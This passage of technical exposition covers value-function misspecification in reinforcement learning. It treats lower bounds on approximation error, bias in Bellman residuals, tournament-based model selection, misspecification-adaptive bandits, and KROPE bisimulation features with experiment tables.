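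Data can also establish a lower bound on $\eta$ itself. Suppose some coefficients $c_i$ make the feature vectors cancel, so that $\sum_i c_i\varphi_i=0$. Every linear function then satisfies $\sum_i c_i\varphi_i^\top\theta=0$, which gives

$$\eta\ \ge\ \frac{\big|\sum_i c_i\,q^\pi(s_i,a_i)\big|}{\sum_i|c_i|}.$$

In the earlier example with features 1 and 2 and values 1 and 3, the coefficients $(2,-1)$ give a bound of $|2-3|/3=1/3$, which equals $\eta$. If the learner estimates each value from 100 rollouts whose returns have a standard deviation of 1, the estimated bound has a standard error of about 0.07.

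No sample gives an upper bound on $\eta$, because $\eta$ is a maximum over all pairs and an unvisited pair can have any value. If 1,000 randomly drawn pairs all fit perfectly, the share of misfitting pairs under the same distribution is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, but the gap at the misfitting pairs may be arbitrarily large.

### The Bellman residual

Recorded data often contain no returns from the policy being evaluated, so practitioners check one-step consistency instead. The Bellman residual of a prediction $f$ is $f-T^\pi f$, the gap between the prediction and the mean of its one-step target. It is zero at every state-action pair only if $f=q^\pi$.

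The difficulty is that $T^\pi f$ averages over next states, and a recorded transition shows only one of them. Let $\delta=f(s,a)-r-\gamma f(s',\pi)$ be the one-step error, where $f(s',\pi)$ averages over the actions of $\pi$. As van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, write it,

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^2]=\mathbb{E}\big[(f-T^\pi f)^2\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(r+\gamma f(s',\pi)\mid s,a)\big].$$

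The variance term depends on $f$, unlike the noise in regression on returns, and is smaller when $f$ takes similar values at all possible next states.

For example, suppose a pair $z$ has reward 0 and leads with equal probability to $x$, which has reward 1, or $y$, which has reward 0. The episode ends after $x$ or $y$, and there is no discounting. The data contain all three pairs equally often.

| Candidate | $z$ | $x$ | $y$ | Mean squared residual | Variance term | Mean of $\delta^2$ |
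|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Flattened values | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.042 | 0.021 | 0.063 |

The wrong candidate has the lower squared error, and more data will not change this. With a simulator, we can remove the bias by double sampling, which means drawing two independent next states from each pair and multiplying the two errors. Jiang and Xie trace this method to Baird (1995). At $z$, the true values give an error of $+0.5$ or $-0.5$ independently in each draw, so the products average to zero. Recorded data rarely include a second draw from the same pair.

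A second regression can replace the second draw. It fits a function $g$ to the one-step targets and subtracts the squared error of that fit as an estimate of the variance. This is correct only if the class of functions $g$ is chosen from contains $T^\pi f$. If $g$ is linear in the same features, the features must be complete for $\pi$, which is often what is in doubt. For example, the LSTD solution is the best linear fit to its own one-step targets, so its estimated residual is always zero, whatever its true residual is.

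### What a small residual shows

Even a correctly measured residual can mislead. In the earlier two-state example with values 1 and 3 and $p=\gamma=0.9$, LSTD predicted 2.16 and 4.32. Its true residuals are $-0.03$ and $0.13$, with a root-mean-square size of 0.05 on the data, but its predictions are off by 1.16 and 1.32. The second state leads back to itself, so its residual accumulates over the following steps. The general bound is

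$$\max|f-q^\pi|\le\frac{\max|f-T^\pi f|}{1-\gamma},$$

and this example attains it, since $0.132/0.1=1.32$.

The bound needs the largest residual over all state-action pairs, but the data only provide an average over the recorded pairs. Jiang and Xie express the error in the policy's estimated value from the start exactly, as the average residual under the discounted state-action distribution of $\pi$, divided by $1-\gamma$. If that distribution's probabilities are at most $C_\pi$ times the data's, the error is at most $\sqrt{C_\pi}/(1-\gamma)$ times the root-mean-square residual. For a root-mean-square residual of 0.05, $\gamma=0.9$ and $C_\pi=4$, this bound is 1. Positive and negative residuals can cancel in the average, so the estimated policy value may be right even when the estimated function is wrong.

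A large residual is evidence against a particular function, but not necessarily against the features. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, proposes fitting value functions by ridge regression on data from a random policy and treating growth in held-out residuals with the horizon as a sign that the linear class is misspecified. Such growth is a good reason for concern, but bootstrapping can also cause it by amplifying sampling errors, even when $\eta=0$. In the process with states $u_1$ to $u_4$, for example, skipping states fixes the problem without new features. Comparing the one-step fit with a fit to complete returns, where those are available, is therefore a useful check.

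### Choosing among candidate value functions

Different features and settings produce different fitted functions. The natural way to choose among them is to take the one with the smallest squared error on held-out returns from $\pi$. If the data are instead separate transitions from another policy, Jiang and Xie point out that standard methods cannot choose even between two candidates when one of them is exactly right, unless the user supplies a further class of functions that contains the backups.

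Xie and Jiang (2020), in *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability*, solve this problem with a tournament. They want to find $q^*$, and compare two candidates $f$ and $f'$ as follows:

1. Round the predictions of both candidates to a grid, and put state-action pairs in the same group if they agree on both rounded predictions.
2. Compute the one-step targets of $f$ and average them within each group.
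3. Score $f$ by the root-mean-square gap between its predictions and these group averages.

The averages replace the missing second draw. In a large process, many different pairs may resemble $z$ in the example, each recorded once. Both candidates predict 0.5 for all of these pairs, so the pairs form one group, and the average of their targets is close to the mean.

If $q^*$ is one of the two candidates, it passes the comparison because it is constant on each group up to rounding. It is also the only function that passes, because regression on groups never increases the largest error and the discounted backup shrinks it. The tournament scores each candidate against every other and selects the one whose worst score is lowest. Comparisons between two wrong candidates may be meaningless, but they don't affect this argument, because $q^*$ scores low in all of its comparisons and every wrong candidate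 is compared with $q^*$ once and fails.

The guarantee requires the strict form of coverage that also considers the next states of unreachable pairs. Let $C'$ be its constant, $V$ the largest possible return, and $\eta$ the largest error of the best candidate. With high probability, the greedy policy for the selected function loses at most

$$\frac{(4+8\sqrt{C'})\,\eta}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\epsilon V$$

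after a number of transitions of order $C'^2\log(N)/(\epsilon^4(1-\gamma)^8)$ for $N$ candidates, omitting other logarithms. For $C'=20$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, that is about $4\times10^{14}$ before the logarithm, and the factor on $\eta$ is about 4,000. The computation is much lighter. According to *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), it takes on the order of $N^2n$ operations for $n$ data points, or $4\times10^8$ for 20 candidates and a million transitions.

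Later methods avoid the groups by multiplying the one-step error by a test function of the current state-action pair and averaging the product. The error is not squared, so there is no variance term. In its basic form, LSTD-Tournament, from *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025), uses the candidates as test functions. Its guarantee weakens when two candidates are nearly proportional, which can easily happen with similar settings.

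Van der Laan and colleagues use the differences between candidates instead. Their reasoning starts from the unknown error $e=f-q^\pi$. The Bellman residual of $f$ is $e$ minus the discounted average of $e$ one step later, so multiplying by $e$ and averaging gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e\,(f-T^\pi f)\big]=\mathbb{E}[e^2]-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[e(s,a)\,e(s',\pi)\big].$$

This average controls the squared error if the last term is not too large. The difference between $f$ and a nearly correct candidate is close to $e$, and taking the worst case over all differences makes it unnecessary to know which candidate is nearly correct. A penalty on large test functions allows for the case where no candidate is exactly right, and the guarantee then compares the selected function with the best one available.

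The condition on the last term can fail. For example, in the two-state process with $p=0.9$ and $\gamma=13/22$, where LSTD fails, the right-hand side is zero for every linear candidate. A second version of the method removes the condition by reweighting the data toward the states that $\pi$ visits, but it has to estimate the weights. The unweighted version was often more accurate than LSTD-Tournament in experiments on the Hopper robot and comparable to it on the DeepOPE benchmark.

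### Learning without knowing η

A learner that only has to act well may not need to measure $\eta$. In contextual bandits, which are one-step problems whose available actions change from round to round, earlier algorithms used a known bound on $\eta$ to decide how much to explore. Foster, Gentile and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits*, remark that the misspecification does not appear to be estimable without knowledge of the true mean rewards. Their method therefore does not try to estimate it. It runs several copies of a base algorithm, tuned to different levels of misspecification, and a master algorithm shifts rounds toward the copies that perform well. For linear models, the regret over $T$ rounds is of order

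$$d\sqrt T\log T+\bar\eta\,\sqrt d\,T,$$

which matches the best possible rate for a known level, up to logarithms. Here $\bar\eta$ is the root mean square, over rounds, of the largest misfit among the available actions. If the misfit is 0.5 in 1% of rounds and zero otherwise, $\eta=0.5$ but $\bar\eta=0.05$. With $d=100$, the second term is then 0.5 per round instead of 5, which would exceed the largest possible loss of 2.

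*Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles* (Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey, 2021) uses no master algorithm. Its learner returns to a safe policy when there is evidence that misspecification is raising the regret. For linear bandits with losses an adversary may change, *Bypassing the Simulator* (2023) also removes the need to know the misspecification level, with an extra factor of order $\log T$.

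These methods adapt to the misspecification but do not remove it, and the linear bound keeps its factor of $\sqrt d$. Disagreement-based regression also limits the resulting error without improving the features.

### Adding features

The residuals from repeated rollouts show where to look for a missing feature. In the process with states $s_1$ to $s_4$ and a single constant feature, the averages at step 2 lie 0.5 below the fit in $s_2$ and 0.5 above it in $s_3$. Adding a feature that separates the two states eliminates the misfit at that step for every policy. In general, though, a feature that matches one policy's residuals repairs the fit only for that policy.

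Going from 100 to 200 features increases the worst-case factor $\sqrt d$ by 41%, so $\eta$ has to fall by at least 29% for the bound $\eta\sqrt d$ to improve. It also doubles the variance of the fit.

Since extra features can break Bellman completeness, a learner that bootstraps has to take the transitions into account when choosing them. For the case where the true process belongs to a known set, Jiang and Xie describe a general construction that adds to the function class the backup of every function in it under every process in the set, and repeats this about $H$ times. For one policy with known transitions and linear features, this amounts to adding the reward function and each feature's average value one step later.

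In the two-state process, both states lead to $s_1$, so the feature's value at the next state is always 2. Adding a constant feature therefore makes the features complete, which is why it stopped fitted Q-evaluation from diverging. In realistic problems the transitions are unknown, so the learner has to find such features from data.

### Learned features and the KROPE experiments

One approach gives similar features to pairs that behave similarly. Pavse, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Offline Value Function Learning with Bisimulation-based Representations*, define the similarity of two state-action pairs $x$ and $y$ by their rewards and by the similarity of what follows:

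$$k(x,y)=1-\frac{|r(x)-r(y)|}{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[k(x',y')\big],$$

where $x'$ and $y'$ are independent next pairs under the policy. Their method, KROPE, trains features whose inner products $\varphi(x)^\top\varphi(y)$ approximate $k(x,y)$.

If the match is exact and $\Sigma$ is invertible, every eigenvalue of $\gamma\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma_+$ is at most $\sqrt\gamma$ in absolute value, so fitted Q-evaluation converges. The proof multiplies the equation for $k$ by the features on both sides and relies on the matrix of reward similarities having no negative eigenvalues. For $\gamma=0.99$ the bound is about 0.995, so convergence may be slow. Exact KROPE features are also Bellman complete for the policy if no two groups of equivalent pairs have the same reward. Neither result guarantees accuracy. Pavse and colleagues note that when transitions are random, two pairs with different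 values may receive the same features.

They first tested the method on small random processes with 8 states and 5 actions, or 40 state-action pairs. For each number of features $d$, they trained 30 sets of features with each method and measured the realizability error (the squared error of the best linear fit to the true values) and the share of runs in which all eigenvalues were below 1 in absolute value.

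| Features | Realizability error | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| up to 30 | depends on the method, favorable for KROPE | all KROPE runs stable |
| 40 | zero for every method | no longer assured for every method |
| 50 | zero for every method | every method produced unstable features |

The error is zero from $d=40$ because 40 independent features can represent any function on 40 pairs. Zero error does not ensure stability, since the earlier two-state process had $\eta=0$ but an error multiplier of 1.52.

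Redundant features probably caused the instability in the experiment. With 50 features and 40 pairs, $\Sigma$ has rank at most 40 and no inverse, and even at $d=40$ it may be nearly singular. In exact arithmetic, 40 independent features would be stable if the data cover every pair, because they can represent every backup and the eigenvalues are then those of the transition matrix times $\gamma$. One competing method, which trains features for completeness and exploration, had the opposite problem. It was stable up to $d=40$ but had a high realizability error at lower dimensions.

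The second set of tests used neural networks on 13 datasets of simulated control tasks, with 100,000 transitions each. After training, the researchers froze the last hidden layer and ran fitted Q-evaluation on it. The table gives the squared error of the estimated values at the start, averaged over 20 runs. An error of 1 is no better than using the values of a random policy, and "diverged" means an error of 10 or more. ROPE is an earlier method based on the same idea of similarity.

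| Dataset | Features trained on values only | ROPE | KROPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPoleSwingUp | diverged | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| CheetahRun | 0.0 | diverged | 0.0 |
| FingerEasy | diverged | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Cheetah, random data | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Walker, medium and expert data | diverged | 0.1 | diverged |
| Number diverged, of 13 | 10 | 5 | 3 |

KROPE was the most stable of the three, but on the random Cheetah data its stable estimate was useless. Its training also uses bootstrapped targets, which probably caused its three failures.

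Pavse and colleagues measured completeness on four of these tasks, by how well a linear map of the features predicts the reward and the discounted next features. They did not report the realizability error on any of the tasks. KROPE had a lower completeness error than the value-trained features on all four, but across methods this error predicted accuracy poorly. On WalkerStand, features trained with a penalty on the similarity of successive pairs had a completeness error of 66.1 and a value error of only 0.1. This may be partly because the measure depends on the scale of the features. Multiplying them all by 10 raises the next-feature part of the error a hundredfold without changing which predictions are possible.

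When the value-trained network's own output was used instead of a refitted last layer, the estimates were reasonably accurate. With some settings they were better than KROPE's, although KROPE was less sensitive to the settings. The ten divergences in the table therefore came from combining the network's frozen features with a linear refit, and the same network could still give usable predictions when gradient descent trained all its layers together.
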